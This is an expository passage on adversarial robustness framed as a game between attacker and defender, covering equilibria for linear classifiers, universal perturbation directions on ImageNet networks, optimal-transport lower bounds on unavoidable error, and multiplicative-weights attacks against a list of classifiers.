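The attack moves every point of one class by the same vector and every point of the other class by its negative. To prove that this is an equilibrium, we hold the attack fixed and let the defender change w. Near w*, the weights keep their signs, so the loss on the altered points equals the formula that w* minimises. This makes w* a local minimum. Because the loss is convex in w, w* is also a global minimum, so the defender cannot reduce the loss by changing w.

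The condition on zero entries excludes features that are too weak to survive the attack. Suppose one feature averages 0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones, and the radius is 0.3. An attacker who moves it by the full radius changes the averages to −0.2 and 0.2. The feature then predicts the label better than before, but with the opposite sign, so a defender who knows the attack can use it.

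Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) solve this case in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a different loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) plus a penalty on large weights. They assume that the features are independent once the label is known, and that each feature's averages in the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker moves strong features by the full radius but moves weak ones only until their average is zero. The attacker still moves all examples in a class by the same vector. The defender gives the weak features no weight, and every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier.

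Balcan and colleagues also show that the players may never reach this equilibrium by taking turns. Whenever the defender gives a weak feature a positive weight, the attacker pushes that feature's average past zero, and the defender's next weight for it is zero or negative. They tested this with one feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak ones. Training by turns produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered input correctly but none robustly. When they put the formula for the worst-case shift into the training loss, the classifier was right about 70% of the time with or without an attack. The strongest attack on the current classifier can be a poor attack on the class, even when both players compute their best responses exactly.

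In these examples the attack may reduce only the margin, but it causes unavoidable errors if the classes overlap. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) consider two equally common, normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance. They prove that moving one class by a vector z and the other by −z is the best attack against every possible classifier, not only linear ones, and that the best classifier against this attack is linear. With means at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1 and a radius of 0.3, the attack raises the lowest possible error rate from 15.9% to 24.2%. Moving both classes by the same vector would leave it at 15.9%. Once the radius reaches half the distance between the means, the defender can do no better than guess, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019)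 also shows.

One vector per class is not always the best attack. Bose and colleagues computed attacks on a standard test set whose two classes form interlocking crescents. Against linear classifiers, the attack moved each crescent as a block, but against classifiers that could use polynomials of the inputs, it pushed the corners of the crescents towards each other, which requires different changes for points of the same class. An attacker using one vector per class on new inputs also has to know their correct labels.

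### Universal directions

The attack on linear classifiers moves every point along the same line, forwards or backwards depending on its label. Choi and Farnia generalise this to a universal direction, a unit vector u such that each input x moves to x + τu, with the number τ chosen for that input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used such perturbations in their retraining experiment, where they scaled a fixed vector by the smallest amount that fooled the network on each image.

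To find the best direction against a known classifier f, the attacker solves

maximise over ‖u‖ ≤ 1: (1/N) Σ max over |τᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + τᵢu), yᵢ)

One of Choi and Farnia's two algorithms does this by gradient ascent. For each batch of images, it takes several steps on the sizes τᵢ and then one step on u. The other algorithm uses an approximation for small moves. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image i, and replace the limit on τᵢ with a penalty of (λ/2)τᵢ². The gain from moving image i is then about

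τᵢ(u·gᵢ) − (λ/2)τᵢ²

The best τᵢ is (u·gᵢ)/λ, which gives a gain of (u·gᵢ)²/(2λ). The best direction u therefore maximizes the average of (u·gᵢ)². This is the eigenvector of M = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the top principal component of the uncentered gradients. The best single vector instead points along the mean gradient.

The mean gradient and the top principal component of the gradients can be at right angles. Suppose half of the images have the gradient (1, 0.2) and the other half have (−1, 0.2). The mean is (0, 0.2), so a single vector should point along the second axis, where it raises the average loss by 0.2 per unit of length. The top principal component is the first axis, where an attacker who chooses the sign for each image can raise the loss by 1 per unit of length.

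The quality of the approximation depends on how quickly the gradient changes. If it changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, and λ is greater than ρ, the principal component achieves at least (λ − ρ)/(λ + ρ) of the best possible penalised gain, which is half when λ = 3ρ. A large λ keeps perturbations small, so the guarantee is of little use for an attack with a large radius.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, estimate how many samples an attacker needs to find the principal component. If gradients have length at most G, inputs have n entries, and the two largest eigenvalues of M differ by Δ when M is computed over the whole distribution, then with probability at least 1 − η the angle between the estimated and the true direction satisfies

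sin(angle) ≤ (4√2 G²/Δ) √(ln(4n/η)/N)

With n = 128, η = 0.05 and a large gap of Δ = G²/2, about 4,700 samples are enough to bring the angle below 30 degrees. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically with n, but it quadruples when the gap is halved.

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already built universal attacks from matrices, using singular vectors of the derivative matrices of a network's hidden layers. An attacker can compute such a vector once and rescale it to any radius, but then adds the same vector, at the same size, to every input.

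### An equilibrium for directions

A defender who knows the direction can't cancel it with a shift, because the sign varies between inputs. But some classes allow another reply. The defender can remove the component of every input along u and classify what is left:

f(x − (u·x)u)

Any change τu then disappears, whatever its size or sign. A fully connected first layer with unbounded weights can remove the component along u in this way. Against such a class, an attacker who perturbs along u can guarantee no more than the lowest loss the defender can reach without that component. In the example on a line, removing it leaves nothing to classify. An ImageNet photograph, however, has about 150,000 pixel values, so removing one component would probably raise a retrained network's loss very little.

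Choi and Farnia prove that a fixed direction can nevertheless be part of an equilibrium. Their theorem is about a simplified game with the payoff

(average loss on unaltered inputs) + η × (average of (u·gᵢ)²)

where η is now a positive weight, and the gradients depend on the network that the defender chooses. The theorem makes two assumptions. To state them, give each classifier the matrix A(f) = ℓI + ηM, where ℓ is its average loss on unaltered inputs and I is the identity matrix.

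- The set of matrices A(f), taken over all classifiers in the class, is convex and compact.
- For every classifier that minimises the largest eigenvalue of A(f), this eigenvalue belongs to only one direction.

The game then has an equilibrium in which the attacker always plays the same direction. In the proof, the attacker chooses a matrix instead of a direction. The allowed matrices include every uuᵀ and all weighted averages of them, so they form a convex set, and the payoff is linear in the attacker's matrix and in A(f). Sion's minimax theorem, which generalizes von Neumann's, then gives an equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the attacker puts all the weight on the eigenvectors of A(f) with the largest eigenvalue. If there is only one, the matrix is uuᵀ for one direction u. If r directions share the largest eigenvalue, the attacker may have to choose a direction at random from the r-dimensional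 space they span.

The uniqueness assumption is mild, and in Choi and Farnia's plots the gradients of trained networks have a single top component. Convexity is a much stronger assumption, because it requires that for any two networks, the class contains a third whose matrix is the average of theirs. Even linear classifiers with two labels don't meet this requirement when the inputs have three or more entries. All the gradients of such a classifier are multiples of w, so A(f) is a multiple of the identity plus a term in one direction. The average of two such matrices usually has terms in two directions, and no single linear classifier has such a matrix. The theorem shows that an equilibrium with a fixed direction is possible, but doesn't establish one for any standard class of networks. The simplified payoff also describes only small perturbations.

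### Directions and vectors on ImageNet

Choi and Farnia tested their attacks with a Euclidean radius of 10% of the average length of an image, two and a half times the relative radius that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. The table gives the fooling rates of three attacks in per cent. The ordinary vector comes from gradient ascent on the average loss. "Fixed size" means that the attacker adds the principal component to every image with the same sign and length, and "tuned" means that the attacker chooses the sign and length for each image.

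| Network | Ordinary vector | Direction, fixed size | Direction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.3 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| CaffeNet | 76.9 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| VGG-19 | 79.8 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 78.8 | 92.7 | 95.2 |

The tuned attack has an unfair advantage over a single vector because it runs a new search to adapt to each image. The fixed-size version allows a fairer comparison. It averages 91.8%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary vector and 94.6% for the tuned attack, so most of the improvement over the ordinary vector doesn't come from tuning.

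But the fixed-size version is a single vector, so it can't do better than the best single vector. Its lead shows that either gradient ascent missed much stronger vectors or a high average loss didn't reliably mean a high fooling rate. The baseline does look weak, since it changed 76.9% of CaffeNet's predictions, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 85.6% on that architecture with a much smaller relative radius. These results support using the principal component to find good vectors, but they are weaker evidence on whether directions are inherently stronger.

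The approximation for small moves doesn't explain why the fixed-size version works so well. In the example with gradients (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), moving every image the same way along the first axis raises the loss on half of them and lowers it by the same amount on the rest. A better explanation is that the decision boundaries are curved, so a long enough step can cross them in either direction.

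Lei and colleagues found the same pattern outside image classification. To attack two neural networks that correct errors in radio transmissions, they added a vector one-thousandth as long as the received signal. With one code and little background noise, one of the networks, ECCT, normally failed on one message in 2,200. Random noise of the same length raised the failure rate to one in 1,700, an ordinary universal vector to one in 360, and a fixed vector along the principal component to one in 150. The principal-component vector did more damage than the ordinary universal vector in all 24 combinations of network, code and noise level.

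Choi and Farnia also tested each attack on the networks it was not built for. Each cell below gives two fooling rates in per cent, first for the tuned direction and then for the ordinary vector.

| Attacked network | Built for ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | CaffeNet | VGG-19 | EfficientNet-V2-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.7 / 71.4 | 74.1 / 62.0 | 56.6 / 36.0 | 67.4 / 54.8 | 61.7 / 51.1 | 60.3 / 42.3 |
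| ResNet-50 | 80.4 / 63.9 | 94.8 / 56.3 | 51.2 / 31.1 | 69.3 / 41.7 | 58.5 / 41.2 | 77.0 / 58.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 54.5 / 31.8 | 57.1 / 35.2 | 90.0 / 67.9 | 45.4 / 31.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 71.0 / 42.3 |
| CaffeNet | 79.2 / 63.1 | 76.2 / 61.4 | 47.0 / 10.5 | 96.3 / 76.9 | 64.9 / 42.7 | 55.0 / 33.8 |
| VGG-19 | 69.8 / 54.0 | 66.7 / 48.4 | 51.8 / 22.2 | 67.4 / 54.0 | 94.6 / 79.8 | 55.4 / 25.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 79.5 / 43.9 | 78.5 / 52.9 | 76.0 / 52.3 | 45.2 / 21.3 | 50.3 / 24.1 | 95.2 / 78.8 |

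The direction did better in all 30 transfers, averaging 63.4% against 42.3%. Directions built for different networks were also more closely aligned. The absolute cosine between two of them was between 0.13 and 0.35, while ordinary vectors were almost exactly at right angles.

Choi and Farnia report no ImageNet transfer rates for the fixed-size version, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain for a single vector. The formula for their transfer score also doesn't specify which network the attacker used to tune the size for each image. If it was the attacked network, the attacker had access that a no-box attacker lacks.

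If the defender can choose only among these six trained networks, the attacker does best with the direction built for ResNet-50, which fools at least 57.1% of images on every network. The best ordinary vector, also built for ResNet-50, guarantees 35.2%. Neither guarantee holds if the defender can retrain and respond with any network of a given architecture, because a network trained to ignore the direction could be fooled much less often.

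## Finding the error that no classifier can avoid

A defender who can choose from a larger class of classifiers can undo more kinds of attack. The largest class contains every classifier, meaning every rule that gives each possible input a label. An error that an attack forces on all of these classifiers is one that no neural network can avoid, whatever its architecture.

### Memorising the attack

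Suppose the attacker alters N inputs and no two inputs with different labels end up at the same point. The defender can then classify every altered input correctly by storing them in a lookup table with their labels, so the attack cannot guarantee an error rate above zero. With cross-entropy, the defender can make the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

A large enough network can replace the table. Because the attacker moves first, the defender only has to fit N fixed points, which is an ordinary training problem. A defender who moves first must memorise the whole region around each input, which is harder, and *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives tighter bounds on how many parameters a ReLU network needs to do this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at a maximum-norm radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.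 Under a ten-step attack, the network labelled about 93% of the training images correctly, so it had nearly memorised the training set in this harder sense, but it labelled only 43.5% of the test images correctly.

For such networks, the maxmin value on a training set is close to zero, so an attack's optimality means very little. If the value is exactly zero, every attack is a maxmin attack, even one that leaves the images unchanged. Considering only classifiers that are accurate on unaltered images doesn't help, because a classifier can look up the altered images and treat all others normally.

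An attack therefore works against the class of all classifiers only where it moves two differently labelled inputs to the same point. Any classifier gives that point a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. A classifier that picks the label at random still makes at least one error on average. Under cross-entropy loss, the best a classifier can do is give each of the two labels a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each input.

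### Counting the forced errors

Two inputs can meet exactly when they are at most 2ε apart. If they are, both can reach the midpoint, and if they are further apart, the triangle inequality rules out any meeting point. Bhagoji and colleagues use this fact to find the best attack on a sample with two classes:

1. Measure the distance between every positive input and every negative input.
2. Join two inputs if their distance is at most 2ε.
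3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of joined pairs in which no input appears twice.
4. Move the two inputs of each matched pair to their midpoint.

Each matched pair forces one error. No input may appear twice, because the attacker can move it to only one place.

For example, let the positives be at 0, 2 and 6 and the negatives at 1.5, 3 and 9. With a radius of 0.5, two inputs can meet if they are at most 1 apart. The positive at 2 can meet the negative at 1.5 or the one at 3, but not both, so the attacker can force one error in six. With a radius of 0.75, the inputs at 0 and 1.5 can also meet. The attacker moves these two to 0.75 and the inputs at 2 and 3 to 2.5, which forces two errors.

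The number of errors an attacker can force depends on which pairs they choose. An attacker who started by pairing 2 with 1.5, the closest pair, would leave 0 and 3 unpaired and force only one error. The table shows how the result changes with the radius.

| Attack radius | A maximum matching | Forced error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | no pairs | 0 |
| From 0.25 to below 0.75 | 2 with 1.5 | 1/6 |
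| From 0.75 to below 1.5 | 0 with 1.5, 2 with 3 | 2/6 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 with 1.5, 2 with 3, 6 with 9 | 3/6 |

### Why no attack can force more

Let M be the number of matched pairs. To prove that the bound is exact, we need a classifier that makes at most M errors whatever the attacker does.

Suppose we can find a set C of at most M inputs that contains at least one end of every join. The defender accepts errors on the inputs in C. No joins remain among the other inputs, so every remaining positive is more than 2ε from every remaining negative. The defender labels a point "positive" if it lies within ε of a remaining positive, and "negative" otherwise. The attacker can't push a remaining positive out of the positive region or a remaining negative into it, so only the inputs in C can be misclassified.

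König's theorem guarantees that such a set exists. To construct it, we start from every positive without a partner in the maximum matching. From a positive, we follow any join to a negative, and from a negative, we go to its partner. We mark every input reachable in this way, including the starting points. C consists of the unmarked positives and the marked negatives.

- **C contains an end of every join.** If the positive end is unmarked, it is in C. If it is marked, the negative end is marked too, either because the path can continue along the join or because the two are partners and the path came through the negative.
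- **C has at most M members.** Every unmarked positive has a partner, because those without one were marked at the start. Every marked negative also has a partner. Otherwise, the path leading to it would start and end at inputs without partners, and exchanging the matched and unmatched joins along the path would give a matching with one more pair. Finally, no matched pair has both members in C, because the partner of a marked negative is marked.

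In the example with radius 0.75, only the positive at 6 has no partner, and it has no joins, so it is the only marked input. C contains the positives at 0 and 2. The defender labels everything between 5.25 and 6.75 "positive" and everything else "negative", and makes exactly two errors under any attack.

The attack guarantees at least M errors and this classifier allows no more, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. Both strategies are pure, so neither player gains by randomising when there are two labels, a finite sample and no restriction on the classifier.

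### Matching distributions

For a distribution, the attacker matches probability instead of individual inputs. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of the positive and negative inputs, and let the two classes be equally common. A coupling is a way of drawing a positive and a negative together so that each still follows its own distribution. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the coupling with the lowest average cost. Here the cost of a pair is 1 if the two inputs are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise. If D is the lowest average cost, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack is

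R = ½ (1 − D)

In the example with radius 0.75, the attacker can match two of the three positives with negatives. D is then 1/3, and R is also 1/3, which agrees with the count of two errors in six. Without an attack, D measures how little the two distributions overlap, and R is the ordinary error rate of the best classifier.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this formula for all measurable classifiers and showed that one of them attains the minimum. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a simpler proof for classifiers whose positive region is a closed set. It uses Strassen's theorem, which does for distributions what König's theorem does for a sample:

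D = sup over closed sets A of [ p₊(A) − p₋(A²ᵋ) ]

A²ᵋ is the set of all points within 2ε of A. The defender protects the positives in A and gives up the other positives, along with any negatives within 2ε of A. The best A minimizes the total loss. In the example, A contains only the point 6, which holds a third of the positives and has no negatives within 1.5.

### More than two labels

With more than two classes, the attacker can move inputs from three or more of them to the same point. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the transport formula to this case. Once the attacker has moved the inputs, the defender does best by choosing the most common class at each point, so the defender's accuracy is the sum, over all points, of that class's probability there. The attacker moves the inputs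 to make this sum as small as possible.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, turned the problem into a linear program for finite samples. Let q_v be the probability that a classifier, which may randomise, labels input v correctly under the worst attack. If the attacker can move several inputs with different labels to the same point, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the labels at that point add up to 1. The defender maximises the average of q under these constraints, and they prove that for every set of q values that satisfies the constraints, there is a classifier that achieves it.

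Suppose three inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle whose sides have Euclidean length 1. If the radius is between 0.5 and about 0.577, perturbations can move any two of the inputs to the same point, but not all three.

- A fixed attack can bring only one pair together, so it guarantees an error rate of 1/3.
- A fixed classifier can protect only one of the three inputs, so its error rate under attack is 2/3.
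- If both players randomise, the error rate is 1/2. The attacker sends each input to one of its two meeting points with equal probability, and the defender chooses between the two possible labels at each meeting point with equal probability.

With three labels, unlike with two, there can be gaps between pure and mixed strategies, and finding the best fixed classifier is NP-hard. Once the radius reaches 0.577, all three inputs can be moved to the centre, and the error rate is 2/3 with or without randomisation. Below that radius, the allowed regions can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point. This can't happen in the maximum norm, where the regions are boxes.

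The number of groups that can meet grows very quickly. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints on the defender, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error rate. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) limits how much this omission can lower the bound and gives faster algorithms based on it. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them didn't change the bound. At radius 4, the bound took about three minutes to compute with pairs and almost three hours with groups of three included. With groups of four, the computation had not finished after a day.

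### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest maximum-norm distance between training images with different labels in four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). Half this distance is the smallest radius at which two images with different labels can be perturbed into the same image.

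| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance | Radius at which images first meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Apart from a few faulty images, no two training images with different labels can be perturbed into the same image at the usual radii, so the unavoidable error on all four training sets is zero. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues set aside three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicated image with two different labels. Such a duplicate forces an error at every radius, even zero. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

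Two images are far apart in the maximum norm if they differ greatly in even one colour channel of one pixel. At a radius of 0.5, however, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the maximum-norm bound for pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and found that it was almost always zero below that radius.

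The conclusion is the same for Euclidean distances at the usual radii. According to Dai and colleagues, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. Two images can be perturbed to the same point only if the radius is at least half the distance between them, so a typical image requires a radius above 4, about eight times the usual 0.5. The unavoidable error on the training set is zero at radius 2. When it appears at larger radii, a few pairs of classes account for most of it. At radius 4, the hardest pair in CIFAR-10 is birds and deer, and at radius 3 the hardest pairs in MNIST are 4 with 9 and 7 with 9.

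Real networks do far worse than these bounds. The best provably robust CIFAR-10 network that Dai and colleagues cite has an error rate of 60% at a Euclidean radius of 1. Collisions between training images can't explain this, so the cause must be the network, its training or the difficulty of generalising to new images. An evaluator also can't tell from the zero bound whether 60% is close to the best that a particular architecture can do.

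### From a sample to new images

Yang and colleagues argue from the measured distances that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle. If different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible member is correct under every attack with a radius below r. This holds for a distribution only if all possible images from different classes are that far apart, and the measurements cover only a sample. They acknowledge this, but expect images close to another class to be rare enough to have little effect on the test sets.

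The unavoidable error on a sample can be much lower than the unavoidable error on new inputs. Suppose positive and negative inputs are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every classifier is then wrong half the time on new inputs, even without an attack. But the inputs in a finite sample almost surely all differ, so the unavoidable error on the sample is zero for a small enough attack radius.

The unavoidable error on a random sample is, on average, no higher than on the whole distribution, so any bias is downward. The classifier with the lowest error rate under attack on the distribution has the same error rate, on average, on a random sample, and a defender who has seen the sample can do at least as well. By the same reasoning, the average unavoidable error does not fall as the sample grows.

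Dai and colleagues' results for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 fit this pattern. The whole training set has about six times as many images of these digits as the smaller samples. The table gives the unavoidable error in per cent.

| Euclidean radius | 1,000 test images per digit | 1,000 training images per digit | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.49 | 1.93 | 2.60 |
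| 3 | 7.73 | 8.77 | 10.98 |
| 3.5 | 21.81 | 22.83 | 25.87 |

These figures don't show where the error would level off with unlimited data. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* tries to address this by replacing each image with many noisy copies. For two CIFAR-10 classes at a Euclidean radius of 3, this raises the lower bound on error from 0 to 25%. But much of that increase comes from the noise, whose standard deviation is half the average distance between images of the two classes. Even without an attack, a classifier would confuse the noisy copies of two images at that average distance 16% of the time. The bound holds for the noisy images, but we can infer little from it about ordinary photographs.

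In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how the unavoidable error changes as the sample grows. They prove that the best attacks and most robust classifiers for a sample converge to those for the distribution. They also show that the optimal payoff on a large sample roughly follows a bell curve around its average. Their proofs rely on a regular penalty for moving an input, whereas the usual attack radius allows moves up to ε without penalty and forbids longer ones.

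A sharp limit of this kind can make the unavoidable error jump. In one of the paper's examples, three equally likely inputs can just meet at one point. Moving one of them away by any distance, however small, separates it from the other two, and the unavoidable error falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Similarly, in the example on a line with radius 0.75, if the negative at 1.5 moves to 1.51, it can no longer meet the positive at 0, and the number of forced errors falls from two to one.

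*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers distributions in which the same input can have different labels and the probability of each label changes smoothly from one input to the next. Its bound on the extra error has two parts. One shrinks as the sample grows, though very slowly if the inputs have many entries. The other depends on the attack radius and remains even with unlimited data. For every small radius, the paper constructs a distribution on which no classifier can avoid an error of the same order as this second part. Photographs with clear labels may not resemble these distributions, but a bound of zero on a training set can't rule out such distributions.

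Even if the unavoidable error on new images is zero, training may not find a classifier that achieves it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions in which the sign of one entry always gives the correct label, so a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for each distribution, but the relation between the other entries and the label is hard to learn from a limited sample.

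## Computing the best attack on a short list of classifiers

A defender who has to pick from a few trained classifiers has much less freedom than one who may use any classifier. Perdomo and Singer worked out how an attacker who knows every classifier on the list can search for the best attack by computer. In some cases, the result is provably close to optimal. They consider the setting realistic because many developers download standard networks instead of training their own.

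They treat one image x, with correct label y, at a time. The attacker chooses a probability distribution q over perturbations v of Euclidean length at most ε, and the defender chooses one of n classifiers c₁, …, cₙ. The payoff is the probability of an error, so the best attack solves

maximise over q: min over i of P( cᵢ(x + v) ≠ y ), with v drawn from q

A single perturbation guarantees 1 if it fools every classifier on the list and 0 otherwise. A mixed attack, which picks a perturbation at random, can guarantee much more than the best single perturbation. Suppose the list has five classifiers and, for each of them, some perturbation fools the other four, but no perturbation fools all five. Then any one perturbation guarantees 0, but an attacker who picks uniformly at random from the five perturbations fools each classifier 80% of the time.

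### Multiplicative weights

To find the mixed attack, the attacker simulates a defender who keeps shifting towards the classifiers that have held up best:

1. Give each classifier the weight 1/n.
2. Find the perturbation with the highest payoff against a defender who draws a classifier according to the weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every classifier that this perturbation fools by 1 − β, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
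4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T perturbations.
5. Attack by drawing one of the T perturbations at random, each with probability 1/T.

This is the multiplicative weights method, which Perdomo and Singer take from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's work on zero-sum games. Let λ be the value of the game in mixed strategies and δ the shortfall the attacker will tolerate. With β = δ/2 and T = 4 ln n / δ² rounds, rounded up, the attack fools each classifier on the list with probability at least λ − δ. For five classifiers and a tolerance of 0.1, this takes 644 rounds. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds, but increasing the list to 100 classifiers at a tolerance of 0.1 only raises it to 1,843.

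The proof tracks the total weight W. It omits the rescaling and gives each classifier a starting weight of 1, so W starts at n. In round t, the perturbation fools classifiers that hold a share Mₜ of the total weight, which is the payoff of that round. These classifiers lose a fraction β of their weight, so W is multiplied by 1 − βMₜ, which is at most exp(−βMₜ). Mₜ is at least λ because the perturbation is a best response, so after T rounds W is at most n·exp(−βλT).

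Now take any classifier, and suppose that L of the T perturbations fool it. Its own weight is (1 − β)ᴸ, which can't exceed the total:

(1 − β)ᴸ ≤ n·exp(−βλT)

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − β) is at most β + β² when β ≤ 1/2, gives

L/T ≥ λ − β − ln n/(βT)

L/T is the probability that the mixed attack fools this classifier. With the values of β and T above, the last two terms add up to δ.

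By the theory of linear programming, some optimal mixed attack uses at most n of the T perturbations, with unequal probabilities, so the attacker doesn't have to keep them all. For long lists, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a bound by Richard Lipton and Neal Young, under which about ln n/(2γ²) equally likely choices come within γ of the optimum. With γ = 0.1, this number is smaller than n only for lists of more than about 280 classifiers.

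### Two classifiers, round by round

In the earlier game, v₁ fools only classifier A and v₂ fools only classifier B. With β = 1/2, each round halves the weight of the classifier that the attack has just fooled.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Best response | Guaranteed payoff of the mix so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | v₁ (a tie) | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | v₂ | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | v₁ (a tie) | 1/3 |
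| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | v₂ | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | v₁ (a tie) | 2/5 |

After round 1, A has weight 1/4 and B has 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker then targets B, and the weights become equal again. The attacker keeps alternating, but the average of its choices settles at half v₁ and half v₂, which is the best mixed attack. The defender's average weights settle at 5/12 and 7/12 instead of one half each because β is large. With β = 0.1, they would be about 0.49 and 0.51.

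### Finding the best response

Step 2 is the hard step. Perdomo and Singer first observe that the payoff takes only finitely many values. With k labels, n classifiers divide the input space into at most kⁿ regions, and each classifier assigns a single label throughout a region. The payoff is therefore constant on each region, so the attacker needs to consider only one point from each region within reach.

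For linear classifiers, every region is convex. If a label has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score at every point between them, because the scores are linear. The attacker can therefore find the shortest perturbation into a region by minimising ‖v‖² subject to n(k − 1) linear inequalities, a standard problem that software solves reliably. The attacker does this for every region, discards the perturbations longer than ε and picks the remaining one with the highest payoff. Five classifiers with three labels give at most 3⁵ = 243 regions.

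These perturbations don't depend on the weights, so the attacker can compute them once and look up the best response in every round. For such a short list, the attacker could skip multiplicative weights and solve the finite game directly by linear programming.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Twenty classifiers with two labels can produce about a million. Perdomo and Singer prove that it is NP-complete to find a perturbation whose payoff equals a given number B. In their construction, the image lies at the origin with the correct label −1, and classifier i predicts +1 when the i-th coordinate is positive. The attacker can fool any chosen set of classifiers by moving each coordinate slightly up or down, and the payoff is the sum of their weights. Finding a perturbation with payoff B therefore requires finding a subset of the weights that adds up to B,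 which is the NP-complete problem Subset Sum.

But an attacker wants the highest payoff, which is easy to get here by slightly increasing every coordinate, so the theorem doesn't show that best responses are hard to find. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) does show this, by proving that deciding whether any allowed perturbation reaches at least a given payoff is NP-hard, even for two labels and equally weighted linear classifiers.

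### A convex substitute and its condition

For longer lists, Perdomo and Singer replace the error with a loss that is easier to optimise. If a linear classifier with two labels has the score w·x + b and the correct label y is 1 or −1, its reverse hinge loss is

max( y(w·(x + v) + b), 0 )

This loss measures how far the classifier is from making a mistake, is zero once the classifier is wrong, and is convex in v. The attacker minimises the weighted sum of these losses by projected gradient descent, which comes within δ of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to ε²/δ².

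If some allowed perturbation fools every classifier on the list, the sum can reach zero and the minimum corresponds to a best response. This condition is very restrictive, because when it holds, a single perturbation guarantees a payoff of 1 and the attacker doesn't need to mix perturbations.

The method can fail when no single perturbation fools every classifier. Suppose the perturbation is (a, b), with length at most 1, and classifier A makes a mistake when a exceeds 0.9, and B when b exceeds 0.9. The perturbation (1, 0) fools A and (0, 1) fools B, so choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees a fooling probability of 1/2. With equal weights, the average reverse hinge loss is 0.45 at (1, 0) but only 0.19 at (0.71, 0.71), so the method chooses the latter, which fools neither classifier. The two classifiers' losses are equal there, so the weights stay equal and every later round repeats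 the same choice, which leaves the attack with a guarantee of 0. If the length limit were 1.3, the same method would find (0.92, 0.92), which fools both.

### What neural networks take away

The regions of a neural network aren't convex, so the exact method no longer works. Perdomo and Singer use a version of the reverse hinge loss that depends on the lead z of the correct label's score over the highest wrong score:

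max( 2/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) − 1, 0 )

This function of v lies between 0 and 1 and is zero when the network is wrong. It isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor perturbation even when a much better one exists. The payoff in a round can then fall below λ, in which case the proof for multiplicative weights no longer applies.

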